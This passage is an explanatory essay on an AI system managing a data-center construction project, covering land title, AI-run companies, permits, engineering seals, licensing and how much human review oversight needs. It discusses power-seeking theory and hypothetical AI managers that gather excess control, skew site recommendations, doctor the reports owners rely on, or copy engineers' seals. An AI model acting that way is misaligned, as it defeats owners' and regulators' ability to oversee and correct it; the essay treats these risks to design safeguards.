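# AI as construction manager: land, permits, contracts and control of the site

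## How a construction project is run, and what power means for an AI that runs it

Construction management is the work of planning a building project, buying what it needs and coordinating the people who build it. On a large project, it begins with the search for land and ends, often years later, when the builder hands over the building. Much of the work consists of meetings and documents such as schedules, drawings, quotes, contracts, permit applications and claims for payment. An AI system could in principle do much of this work. An *AI manager* is an AI system that plans and runs a construction project on behalf of an *owner*, the person or company that holds the land or lease, pays for the project and can end it.

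Besides plans, putting up a building requires a right to the land and the authority to spend money and send a crew home. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, worry about AI systems gathering this kind of control. How much control an AI needs to run a building site is therefore both a practical and a theoretical question.

In a fictional project, a company has $500 million to build a data center, a building that houses computers along with their power supply and cooling. The project takes 300 *commitments*, meaning signed orders or contracts that oblige the owner to pay. The 40 largest, about 13% of them, total $425 million, or 85% of the money. They average about $10.6 million each and include the main building contract, the transformers, the backup generators and the cooling plant. The other 260 total $75 million,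 average under $290,000 each, and cover things like soil tests, fencing and site offices.

### From site to handover

The owner chooses the site. Before buying the land, an owner will often buy an option, which is the right to purchase it at an agreed price within a set time. The owner uses that time to learn whether the ground can support the building and whether zoning rules allow it. For a data center, the electricity supply matters at least as much as the soil, because a low land price doesn't make up for a six-year wait for the utility to connect the site.

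Next the owner tells a designer, usually an architect with a team of engineers, how much computing the building must house, how reliable it must be and what it may cost. The designer decides how to meet those demands and produces drawings and specifications precise enough for a contractor to price. The owner can ask for changes to the design as often as the budget allows, but licensed professionals are responsible for its technical content.

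Few owners pay for all of this in cash. A lender decides whether the project is worth the risk, how much of the owner's money must go in first, and what security to take, normally a mortgage on the site. The lender then releases the loan in installments as the work advances, usually after its own inspector has visited, and can stop paying if the project runs over budget. This gives the lender a say in the project long after the loan agreement is signed.

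The permitting authority, usually a city or county building department in the United States, decides whether the drawings meet the building code and whether work may begin. Other agencies may have to rule on exhaust from the backup generators or on cooling water. None of them decides whether the data center is a sensible investment.

Procurement means choosing suppliers and signing contracts with them. The owner picks a *general contractor*, the firm that agrees to build the project and hires subcontractors for parts of it, subject to any veto the owner has kept. When costs run over, the contractor mostly pays under a fixed-price contract, while the owner mostly pays under a cost-plus contract, in which the contractor bills its costs and adds a fee. Owners of data centers often order transformers and generators themselves, well before a contractor arrives, because the factories have long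 waiting lists.

Once building starts, the general contractor decides the sequence and methods of the work and runs the site day to day. Each subcontractor directs its own crews and machines, and a few of the machines now work without a driver. The designer answers questions when the drawings don't match the site, which happens regularly. The owner decides on changes to the building and pays for them.

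Public inspectors come at fixed points, such as before concrete covers the reinforcing steel, and can refuse to let work continue. In a data center, engineers also run the power and cooling under load and make parts fail on purpose to see whether the backups take over. When the building passes, the authority certifies that people may use it. At *handover*, the builder then gives the finished facility, with its keys and system credentials, to the owner or the company that will operate it.

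The real order is messier than this. Crews may pour foundations while the designer is still drawing the upper floor, and the owner may have paid for the generators before the last permit arrives. But no single party ever controls everything. For example, the owner can end the project but cannot approve its own drawings, and the building department can stop the work but cannot order materials.

### Why control of a building site counts as power

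An AI manager could do harm in ordinary ways, by ordering the wrong transformers or missing a permit deadline. The worry about power is that people could lose control of a capable planning agent, which would then work against their efforts to stop it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts this with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, where the damage can be terrible but is passive. Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance that such agents would cause an existential catastrophe before 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and raised the estimate to more than 10% a year later.

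Carlsmith's argument for expecting such behavior is informal. Almost by definition, more control over people and things will usually help a system achieve its objective, whatever that is. A system that plans using a model of the world good enough to predict what control would bring therefore has a reason to acquire control and keep it, even though nobody gave it that goal. If its objective is also wrong in some way, it will use the control to pursue the wrong objective. He suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking", since a planner with more options is more likely to have a good one.

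The resources he names as useful for a very wide variety of objectives are money, material goods, computing power, infrastructure, energy, skilled labor and social influence. Apart from social influence, these are roughly what the data center project needs. A construction manager handles such resources all day for innocent reasons, which makes building work a good test of the argument.

Carlsmith had little experimental evidence in 2021. OpenAI had trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take the blocks and lock them in place, and later to lock the ramps that the seekers had been using to get in. They learned to control resources without being rewarded for controlling them. However, this happened in a simple simulation where the trainers did nothing to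 discourage the behavior, and Carlsmith questions how much planning it involved.

One objection Carlsmith considers is that people make plans too, and most of them don't spend their lives grabbing power. He replies that this depends on how hard power is to get and what opportunities people have. Hardly anyone sets out to found a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. This matters for construction because an AI manager that only drafts schedules would have to break into the owner's accounts before it could misuse the budget, while one that holds the payment credentials could misuse it without breaking in.

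The other objection is that humans want power because of how they evolved, and AI systems do not share that history. Carlsmith thinks this misses the argument, which rests on the usefulness of power, not on human nature. But he grants a stronger version of the objection, that developers might be able to train systems not to seek power if they tried, whereas human evolution involved no such effort. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and wrongly sends all the electricity to one town, yet never considers plans that would extend its own control. Such a system is possible, but it would have to keep passing over plans that it was well placed to recognize as effective, which he calls "a delicate dance". He also lists this whole step of the argument among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. The case is easier for a system with sound objectives. It would also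 find power useful, but its objectives can rule out some ways of getting it.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines *power* as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which gives us a way to compare the power of two AI managers. An agent's power is how well it could do at each of many different goals from its present position if it made the best possible choices, averaged over all those goals. Money gives a person power in this sense because it helps with most goals, while a person tied to a chair has little power because they would do badly at nearly all of them. An action is power-seeking, compared with some alternative, if it leads to a position with a higher average.

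Under this definition, the data center's budget counts as power before it is committed. An AI manager free to spend $500 million in cash could pursue almost anything on the list. Once the manager has spent $10 million of it on a concrete slab, that slab is useful only for supporting one building.

Turner and colleagues turn the idea into a formula and prove that, in many simplified environments where an agent can be shut down, most goals make it optimal for the agent to stay running and keep its options open. The theorem applies to agents that choose optimally, which trained AI systems do not, and they make no claim about when real systems might seek power on a large scale. Their measure of power is an average over goals, so it also depends on which goals are included. If the only goal were to be switched off, the switched-off state would count as the most powerful one available.

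Having some power is not a fault under this definition, since a crane operator also has some. The concern with an AI manager is *excess power*, which is power beyond what its assigned task needs. A *power penalty*, a term in an AI's objective that lowers its score as its power grows, would ideally discourage this excess. Estimating the excess requires first working out what the task needs.

### Four levels of authority

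Human practice gives some reason to think an AI manager could plan a project while others hold the rights. Some owners hire a construction manager as agent, a firm that schedules the work, compares bids and watches the site for a fee, while the owner signs the contracts. Others hire a construction manager at risk, who signs the subcontracts and usually guarantees a maximum price. Owners get large buildings out of both arrangements, so at least among humans the planning can be separated from a good part of the control. The comparison is imperfect because a human firm has a reputation to lose, can be ordered by a court to pay damages, and works at a speed its client can follow, whereas an AI could make decisions faster than anyone at the owner's office can read them.

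The answer also depends on what the AI may do without asking. Suppose the data center needs backup generators. The AI manager could have any of four levels of authority over the purchase:

1. It advises. The AI manager compares the quotes and recommends a supplier. A person negotiates, writes the order and signs it.
2. It prepares documents for a human signature. The AI manager drafts the order, complete and ready to send, but the owner owes nothing until a person signs.
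3. It acts within limits. The AI manager signs orders on the owner's behalf up to a set amount, or only for certain kinds of goods. It can buy the fence around the generators by itself and has to bring the generators to a human.
4. It acts with general authority. The AI manager buys the generators, and can replace the supplier or dismiss the general contractor, without asking first. The owner can still withdraw this authority, but learns of particular decisions afterward.

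One AI manager can hold different levels for different tasks. It might advise on the design, prepare the permit applications and buy within limits. If the owner set the limit so that the AI could make the 260 small commitments but not the 40 large ones, it would sign most of the contracts and commit 15% of the money.

These levels are hard to separate in software. Samsami argues in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* that an AI agent stops being advisory as soon as it has permission to write records into a project's document system. If an AI moves the electricians from Thursday to Tuesday in the shared schedule, a crew turns up on Tuesday even though the AI has signed nothing. Samsami looks at what an agent may read and write, because its write access determines how far its mistakes can spread.

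A human signature also doesn't guarantee that the person checked what they signed. Samsami points to four decades of research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, which grows stronger when checking is laborious. She wants firms to state their review capacity as a number and compare it with the volume of output that people have to review. For the data center's 300 commitments, a person who spends two hours on each needs 600 hours, or about fifteen working weeks. At two minutes each, the review takes ten hours and produces identical signatures. Many of those signatures would be in ink, since the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) reports that 43% of respondents to a survey by the software firm Bluebeam still relied on physical signatures.

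In late 2026 construction firms use AI mainly to advise and to draft, and few use it throughout the business. The AGC (2026), a trade association of US contractors, reports that 61% of firms use AI or plan to invest more in it, up from 44% a year before. Samsami (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents in Construction*, breaks this down by task, with 45% applying it to office work, 23% to estimating and 20% to design and preconstruction. In a worldwide survey for the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026), in *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026*, found that 39% of construction respondents were at the stage of early pilots, 19% used AI regularly in particular processes and about 4% had widespread or full use. Loria (2026), in *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs*, summarizes a Berkeley Research Group survey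 in which a much higher 15% reported full integration, but over two-thirds of its North American respondents had invested at least $250,000 in AI within two years, so they are probably not typical. Of the North American respondents, 46% had changed their team structures because of AI and 11% had cut staff, and construction lagged other industries on policies for human oversight. Construction Dive reports that a senior vice president at the contractor Turner Construction used Anthropic's Claude to build, in a couple of days, a tool that finds logic errors and conflicts between trades in a schedule, and that another contractor, Suffolk, is placing AI engineers on its sites to work on design, schedule and process. Samsami also reviewed the research and judged agents built on language models to be mature in none of five areas of construction, though she was rating the weight of published evidence,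 which lags behind the newest models.

Firms that want to go further have to decide which level of authority an agent gets, and it is unclear whose decision that is. Ersoz, McHenry and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic AI-Ready Workflows in Built Environment Organizations*, reviewed 69 studies and observed that whoever defines the software tools an agent can call also decides what the agent may do to the project record. They found no current job description that gives anyone this authority. None of the studies addressed who is liable when an agent changes a building model, a schedule or a register.

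## Land, title and the difference between owning a project and controlling it

By default, the law lets the owner decide what happens to the land under a project, even though it may be unclear who decides what an AI agent can do to the project's records. An owner can keep people off the site, sell it, lease it or mortgage it. Many construction contracts also let the owner dismiss the general contractor partway through without showing fault, as long as the owner pays for the work done so far. A contractor who objects can sue for money but usually can't insist on staying.

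Ownership also covers decisions that nobody thought of in advance. Suppose that halfway through building the fictional $500 million data center, new computers come out that run twice as hot, and the contract for the cooling plant doesn't cover this. Someone has to decide whether to redesign the cooling, carry on or sell the half-finished building. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, calls the right to make decisions that contracts leave open a *residual control right*, and defines owning an asset as holding these rights over it. Hart and John Moore built on this in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), which treats the right to exclude other people from the asset as the central one.

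In their theory, ownership matters because it determines what each side can do if negotiations fail. Suppose a new cooling plant is worth $30 million to the owner and would cost the contractor $10 million to install. If the owner controls the site and could bring in a rival for $14 million, a deal with the existing contractor saves $4 million. Splitting that evenly gives a price of $12 million. If the contractor controlled the site, the owner would have no alternative, and the two would split the whole $20 million gain. The price would then be $20 million, which is $8 million more than if the owner controlled the site.

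To plan a building, an AI manager needs access to the site and information about it, but like a human construction manager, it doesn't need to own the land. Title to a vacant site would let an AI sell it, borrow against it or build something else there. That counts as power in Turner and colleagues' sense, and nearly all of it would be more than the job requires. An AI that has to assemble a site from several parcels might work faster if it could buy them itself, but a narrow authority to sign options on them would provide most of that benefit.

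### The project company, the lease and the lender

On a project this large, the owner usually sets up a separate project company to hold the land, often a *limited liability company* (LLC). The owners of an LLC, called its members, are not normally responsible for its debts. The project company holds the site, signs the contracts and owes the loan, so the parent company doesn't automatically fail if the project does. Whoever controls the project company therefore controls the whole project. Selling the membership transfers the project without a new deed, and an AI with authority to sign for the company could mortgage the land without the AI's name appearing in any land registry.

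Other owners lease the land for several decades and build on it. The tenant runs the site, while the landlord keeps title to the land and often gets the building when the lease ends. Major changes may need the landlord's approval, and the landlord can end the lease if the tenant stops paying rent. For the shops and offices that AI agents have fitted out so far, a legally recognized person or company also had to sign the lease.

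The lender also has a claim on control. Besides holding the mortgage, it often signs agreements with the general contractor and the main suppliers that give it *step-in rights*. If the project company defaults, the contractor has to notify the lender before terminating the contract, and the lender can pay the arrears, take the owner's place and get the building finished. A lender who steps into an AI-managed project would need the drawings, the schedule, the passwords and the ability to keep or dismiss the AI manager. Lenders will therefore probably ask for some of the safeguards a cautious owner would want.

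### Whether an AI can hold title

An AI system is not a legal person in any US state, so it can't own land. A deed that named a piece of software as the buyer would not make the software an owner. However, a company can own land, and the law professor Shawn Bayern argues that software can control a company with no humans left in it. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) sets out four steps:

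1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder gives it an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC, under which the company does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware and any rights in the software to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving no members.

The company could then buy a site, sign contracts and sue at the software's direction. It would still have to obey the law, and it could lose a lawsuit by default if the software couldn't hire a lawyer.

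Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, objects mainly to the last step. Some statutes define an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", and he thinks courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. Bayern answers that a definition doesn't override the operative parts of a statute, some of which allow LLCs without members. Virginia's statute lets an LLC begin without members and sets no default deadline for adding one. But Bayern acknowledges that these provisions exist mainly for "shelf" companies, which lawyers set up in advance for later use. A court could reasonably treat an inactive shelf company differently from one that is building a data center.

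Bayern's fallback is harder to block. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each the sole member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, as the statute requires, but no human is in charge of either. Only one state has to accept this, because other states generally leave a company's internal governance to the state that formed it. A founder could also lie about who the members are. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, wrote in 2018 that human survival might depend on rejecting the premises of Bayern's argument. Bayern argues only about what current statutes permit and leaves the dangers for another time.

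Practical obstacles will probably matter more than the statutes. Banks normally ask which people own or control a company before lending to it, and a utility will want to know who is backing a request for a large power connection. A company with no humans in it might buy a vacant lot for cash, but it would struggle to borrow a few hundred million dollars.

Delaware may create a more official route. Its officials want to test the *artificial intelligence company* (AIC), a company managed by an AI agent. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that it could "hold and dispose of property" at the agent's direction. They argue that companies will use autonomous agents anyway, and that a legal form gives injured parties someone to sue. Both have a stake in the plan, since Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading work on the framework,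 and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

Humans would keep some important rights. Under the June draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an ordinary Delaware company would have to be the AIC's only member during the test and swear that it can terminate the agent. One AIC could not be a member of another, so two AICs could not form Bayern's two-company loop. The AIC would also need enough capital for its business, and the program would end after 30 months, which is shorter than many data center projects.

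The drafter told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that an AIC could do anything a company can do. When asked if that included running a small nuclear power plant, he chuckled and said "fair enough", but did not think a company would try it. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on November 19 that nobody had introduced the bill yet. Spotlight Delaware expects someone to introduce it in 2027. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor in October for documents about the plan.

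Other states are moving the opposite way. Idaho banned legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did in 2024 (Liebman, 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). Utah's *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Legislature, 2024; same wording in a 2026 copy from Counsel Stack) forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood in AI, land or real property. Utah's definition of real property includes any building fixed permanently to land, so a Utah data center couldn't own itself either. But the ban doesn't cover LLCs, so it probably wouldn't stop one from owning land and following an AI's instructions.

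The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to real estate or financial accounts, and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. Any assets an AI system managed would belong to the person responsible for it. The sponsor told News From The States that he wanted courts to hold a human responsible and not "some machine that somebody hid behind". Depending on how courts read "control", the bill could restrict ordinary AI managers, since an AI that pays invoices within a limit arguably controls an account. The bill was still in a House committee in the spring, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed it as pending in June. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislative session ends this month.

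Counts of the states with bans vary. The Regulatory Review includes North Dakota, but Liebman found that legislators there had replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" before passing the bill. The Regulatory Review also listed Tennessee's bill as pending, but JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported in April that the legislature had passed it. AI Law Wiki reports that the governor signed it.

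One objection to AI-run companies, raised by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, is that owners could split their activity among many AI entities with very little capital, leaving injured people with nobody worth suing. Property developers already do something similar when they put each building in its own company. AI adds a risk that Zucca also raises, which is that many entities may run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm at all of them at once. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) worry more about humans losing control, and want the law to require that natural persons control AI systems. For the data center, an ordinary project company with human owners meets that requirement on paper, and the AI manager can do its work without holding title to anything.

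### Buildings that run themselves

Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, built a small meditation cabin called no1s1 (pronounced "no-one's-one") as a step toward a house that could collect its own income, pay for its own upkeep and belong to nobody. A visitor pays a *smart contract*, a program that runs on a blockchain and carries out its terms automatically, and the program unlocks the door. The prototype shows that software can take money and control a door, but owning a house involves much more. For example, the smart contract couldn't appear in court if a neighbor claimed that the cabin stood on her land.

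Ly, Shojaei and colleagues (2026) built a prototype for managing a finished building, described in *Data-driven and distributed governance of building facilities management using decentralized autonomous organization*. It combines a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a *digital twin* and assistants built on language models. A DAO is a group that makes decisions by voting and uses smart contracts to carry them out. A digital twin is a computer model that sensors keep up to date with the real building. The assistants help people understand the data and make decisions. The researchers tested the system's cost, security and ease of use, and interviewed experts. In earlier work, the research group described a building that would manage itself and its own finances.

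In the 2026 system, the language models advise and the members of the organization vote, so the system gives more power to a building's users than to an AI. But the models also influence what the voters know about the building. If every voter relies on the same summary of a broken chiller, the vote may only confirm the summary's recommendation.

### Formal and real authority

Economists studied this problem in human organizations long before language models existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the legal right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A company's owner may have the right to reject any proposal and still approve nearly all of them, because the manager who wrote them knows more.

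In the core of their model, a principal (here the owner) and an agent (here the AI manager) choose among several projects. One of them is best for the owner and worth an amount *B*. Some are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The owner investigates and learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. What happens next depends on who has learned something:

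- If the owner is informed, the owner picks the best project.
- If only the agent is informed, it recommends its own favorite. This is also the owner's favorite with probability *a*, which measures how well their interests match, and is otherwise worth nothing to the owner. The owner accepts, because an expected gain of *a* × *B* is better than nothing.
- If neither is informed, nothing happens.

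So the agent has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, even though the owner keeps the right to decide. The owner's expected gain, before subtracting the cost of investigating, is *E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *a* × *B*.

Suppose the best site for the data center is worth $100 million more to the owner than not building. The AI manager learns what the sites are worth 95% of the time, and its favorite matches the owner's 70% of the time. An owner with only a 5% chance of learning what the sites are worth leaves the choice to the AI in about 90% of cases and can expect to gain about $68 million. If the owner raises that chance to 50%, the AI chooses in about 48% of cases and the expected gain rises to about $83 million. The extra investigation is therefore worth up to $15 million, far more than a second site study costs. These numbers are invented, but the owner would gain from investigating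 more under a wide range of assumptions.

Aghion and Tirole also give a reason for owners not to check too much. A human agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good projects, so *e* falls as *E* rises. This applies less to an AI manager, which can compare another hundred sites for very little money and doesn't get discouraged the way an employee does. An owner who uses AI should therefore be willing to check more. But Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't cover an agent that doctors the evidence the owner uses to check it, and an AI manager that prepares every report could do that.

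Now suppose the owner gets a report that recommends buying one site and lists no alternatives. Rejecting it would leave the owner with no site, so the owner would accept one worth only $20 million to them, even if the AI's list included one worth $100 million. This could happen without bad intentions if the AI's developers scored it on how quickly projects start, since it might then favor a site with a fast grid connection over one with lower running costs. It would be more worrying if the AI favored a site with room to expand because a larger facility would give it more to control, but the report could look the same in both cases.

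### What keeps ownership real

One remedy is to get a rival proposal from someone other than the AI manager, such as a human site consultant or an AI from another developer. Asking the same manager for three sites doesn't help much, because it can put its favorite next to two poor ones. If two advisers each miss the owner's best site 30% of the time, and their misses are independent, both miss it only 9% of the time. If they run on the same underlying model and always make the same mistakes, both miss it 30% of the time. The owner also has to be able to tell which proposal is better, so the proposals should use the same assumptions about power prices and construction costs.

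Once building starts, the owner needs information on cost and progress that hasn't passed through the AI manager, because an owner who sees only a dashboard is relying on whoever supplies its data. The lender's inspector already visits the site before each loan payment, and the owner can ask to receive the inspector's reports directly. An independent cost consultant can compare invoices with what is on the site. Someone should also occasionally check the AI manager's reports in person, for example by counting the generators when it reports that six have arrived.

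Aghion and Tirole list urgency and overload among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority, and both are common in construction. If the option on the land expires on Friday and the recommendation arrives on Thursday, the owner can do little except sign or lose the site. A rule that site recommendations must arrive at least four weeks before the option expires would mostly prevent this. Good sites sometimes come up at shorter notice, but the owner could then pay the seller for an extension, and would at least know what the extra time cost.

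The owner also has to be able to replace the AI manager. Suppose switching to another manager would stop work for eight weeks, and each week of delay costs $1 million. The owner would then put up with any problem that costs less than $8 million, whatever the contract says about termination. Hart and Moore show that assets which are worth little without each other should have the same owner, which suggests a way to lower that figure. The site and the project's records are such assets, since a half-built data center is hard to finish without its drawings, schedule and supplier correspondence. If the AI's vendor owns the records, the owner's right to dismiss the AI is weak. The project company should own the records, in a format that other software can read, and the supplier contracts should be in its name. An owner could test this by having a different manager run the schedule for a week from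 those records alone.

### How much review is enough

Human oversight takes time, and the rules that require it rarely specify how much. Samsami compared the European Union's AI Act with US rules on bridge inspection and engineering licenses and found that both rely mainly on a person to check the AI. She argues that such checks fail when rules require them "without being sized" to the workload. The reviewers often lack the information, the time or the standing to disagree. The main international standards for managing AI risk don't explain how to calculate the time needed either.

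Her example is a contractor who buys one AI platform with five agents to help repair a highway bridge. She finds that each agent is in a different legal position. The one that forecasts costs and schedules isn't subject to any of the laws she reviewed. At two points, one agent uses another's output, and an error there can be taken as fact because nobody checks the handoff. She wants a named person to be responsible for each handoff. A contractor who estimated the review work for each agent separately would leave out the work of checking these handoffs.

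She doesn't give a worked figure for how much review is enough, but a rough one is easy to calculate. The data center involves 40 large commitments and 260 small ones. If a proper review of a large one takes 20 hours, including an independent price check and a call to the supplier, and a small one takes half an hour, the total is 930 hours, or about 23 working weeks for one person. At $200 an hour, that costs $186,000, which is less than 0.04% of the budget. The owner can easily afford that, but scheduling the reviews is harder because the work comes in bursts. If 15 of the large commitments arrive in the same four weeks, they need 300 hours of review, and one full-time reviewer has only 160. The owner then has to hire a second reviewer, delay some orders or accept less thorough reviews.

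The AI manager's schedule changes are harder to review than its commitments, because there are only 300 commitments. If it makes 200 schedule changes a day and each takes three minutes to check, reviewing them all takes ten hours a day. The owner could check only the changes that affect cost or the completion date, plus a random sample of the rest. Or the owner could limit the AI's daily changes to the number people can review, which gives up some of the speed that made the AI attractive.

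A tired reviewer can spend 20 hours on a contract and miss the important clause, so hours alone don't show that a review works. Samsami notes that suppliers of construction AI publish no failure rates, so an owner doesn't know how many errors to expect. But the owner can test the reviewers by planting mistakes in documents that haven't gone out yet. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted mistakes, they are probably missing about 40% of similar real ones, and the owner should slow the AI down or add people. This test works better for accidental errors than for deliberate deception, because an AI manager trying to mislead its owner would choose mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. The owner therefore also needs evidence that the AI can't edit, such as the lender's inspection reports.

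## Permits, licenses and the signatures an AI cannot give

Public authorities check a project on behalf of its neighbors and future users, whereas the lender's inspector works for the lender. Neither the owner nor the AI manager can dismiss the authorities.

A permit application involves four roles, which are easy to confuse because one firm often fills several of them:

- The preparer produces the drawings, calculations and forms.
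- The submitter files them, usually through a government website, and often declares that they are true.
- The permit holder is the person or company that receives the permission and has to obey its conditions.
- The responsible professional is the licensed engineer or architect who answers for the technical content, such as whether the beams can carry the floor.

An AI manager can prepare permit applications, as an AI agent did for a café in Stockholm, and with a login it could also submit them. It can't hold a permit in its own name, for the same reason it can't own land. It also can't be the responsible professional, because US states license human beings as engineers and architects. On the fictional data center, the AI manager might prepare the structural application for an employee of the project company to submit. The project company would then hold the permit, and a structural engineer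 would be responsible for the beams.

### What each approval allows

Zoning approval determines whether the owner may build a data center on the site. If the local rules allow one, planning staff check the plan against fixed standards, such as the maximum height. If the rules don't allow one, the owner needs an exception or a rule change, which a board or council usually votes on after a public hearing.

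An environmental review studies how the project would affect things such as air, water and wildlife. An agency may have to finish one before it can grant a permission, but the review isn't itself a permission. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to carry out these reviews for their own major decisions, sometimes in a long report called an environmental impact statement. A private data center on private land may not need a federal review unless it depends on something like a federal permit or a right of way across federal land.

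The building permit lets construction start, though electrical work, plumbing and grading often need separate permits.

The grid connection requires an agreement with the utility, which first studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load and what upgrades the owner must pay for. Without this connection, the data center cannot draw power from the grid to run its computers. After the last inspections, the certificate of occupancy lets people use the building.

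Most of these approvals give their holder little power in Turner and colleagues' sense, because each is good for one purpose in one place. Permission to build a 40-foot data center on a particular lot doesn't help anyone build a factory across town. The right to draw 100 megawatts from the grid is more general, since it is useful for almost any large computing or industrial project. The project company should therefore be the party to the utility agreement, even if the AI's vendor offers to arrange the power.

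### The engineer's seal

Engineers and architects put a personal seal on the documents they answer for. The legal condition for doing so is *responsible charge*, a licensed professional's personal direction of, and liability for, technical work. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), from North Carolina's licensing board for the two professions, applies this condition to AI in unusual detail. An engineer who uses AI must:

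- direct and review the work while it is in progress as well as when it is finished, with authority to change or reject it
- verify the data that goes into the AI system
- already be competent in that kind of work without AI
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions
- keep records of inputs, outputs and checks
- be capable of reproducing the output without any AI program.

The first requirement rules out the most convenient arrangement, in which the AI manager finishes the drawings overnight and an engineer reviews and seals them in the morning. Even a careful review doesn't meet the requirement, because the engineer didn't direct the work.

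The last requirement could limit what an AI can design. Suppose an AI manager tries 50,000 layouts for the steel frame and picks the lightest one that is safe. No engineer could repeat that search by hand. But the board excludes only AI programs, so an engineer could presumably use ordinary structural software to confirm that the chosen frame is safe. It is unclear whether that counts as reproducing the output. If it does, the rule would have little effect on the project. If the engineer also has to show how the AI arrived at that frame, the rule would exclude many of the designs for which an AI is most useful.

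The Royal Architectural Institute of Canada takes a similar but more general position. It accepts that AI may assist an architect but holds that AI "does not replace the architect's duty of care" or accountability. Neither body objects to AI drafting the work, so their concern is what the human did before sealing it.

A building department can't easily tell how closely an engineer directed the work, because the seal on a drawing looks the same after 100 hours of direction as after a glance. The seal may also be forged. The National Society of Professional Engineers (*PE Matters*, 2025) passes on a warning from Florida's engineering board that an engineer's former colleagues sometimes keep old sealed files and copy the seal onto new plans. NCEES (2026), the national council of state licensing boards, calls fraudulent seals and documents a growing issue.

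Neither warning is about AI agents, but an AI manager with access to the project's files would have what a forger needs. The engineers can reduce this risk by using digital signatures, which show whether anyone has altered a document after signing, and by keeping the signing keys on a device that the AI manager can't reach.

### The contractor's license

A general contractor usually needs a license too. Since a company can't take an exam or supervise a crew, states often require a *qualifying individual*, a person whose knowledge and experience support the company's license. California is one such state.

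The state's contractor law, which FindLaw reproduces, makes the qualifying individual responsible for supervising and controlling the firm's construction operations. It limits "person" to natural persons, which excludes both software and companies. One individual can qualify at most three firms within a year, and only if the firms are related in certain ways, such as common ownership of at least 20%. Breaking these rules is a misdemeanor, punishable by up to six months in jail and a fine of $3,000 to $5,000. The *Application for Original Contractor License* from CSLB, the licensing board, also states that applicants will have to submit fingerprints, which an AI does not have.

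Some contractors get around the requirement by paying to use a license holder's name. Daily Journal's *Top 5 things contractors and subcontractors need to know* describes this practice, called "renting" a qualifier, as one of the most significant licensing violations. An AI-run contractor would have an incentive to do this, because the software could handle the daily management and the company would need a human mainly for the license.

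The law may allow a version of this. Supervision and control can mean "monitoring and being available to assist others" who supervise directly. A contractor might argue that an AI manager is one of these "others". A court could answer that "others" means other people, since the legislature was plainly thinking of site superintendents. Even if the court accepted the contractor's argument, a qualified human would have to monitor the AI and be available to help.

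The required hours are also based on a human working week. Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) defines being actively engaged in the business as working 32 hours a week or 80% of the hours the business operates, whichever is less. If an AI manager ran a site around the clock, 32 hours would cover only 19% of the week.

### Which filings need a person

Suppose the data center needs 80 filings of three kinds. The AI manager can draft all of them, but they need very different amounts of human work.

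| Kind of filing | Number | Who has to sign | Human time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as inspection requests and street-closure notices | 60 | Any authorized user | 10 minutes | 10 hours |
| Company applications and certifications, such as zoning, air permits and the utility agreement | 8 | An officer of the project company | 4 hours | 32 hours |
| Sealed technical packages, such as structural and electrical drawings | 12 | A licensed engineer or architect | 100 hours | 1,200 hours |

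The sealed packages take nearly all of the time, but most of that is design work that a project needs anyway. Six engineers with two packages each could finish the packages in five weeks, while the design is still developing.

For the other filings, waiting for a signature costs more than the signing. If an employee signs once a day, a filing waits half a working day on average. If 15 of the 80 filings could hold up construction, the project would lose up to seven and a half working days, or a week and a half. Delay costs this owner $1 million a week, so the loss would be up to $1.5 million, or 0.3% of the budget.

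If a rejected application means another four-week round of review, a signer who prevents one rejection at a critical moment saves the owner $4 million. Requiring a human signature on the 20 important filings is therefore probably worth the delay, as long as the signer reads them. A mistake in one of the 60 routine filings, such as booking an inspection for the wrong day, wastes a day or two, so the owner could let the AI manager submit these on its own, from an account that can't submit anything else.

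### Filing without supervision

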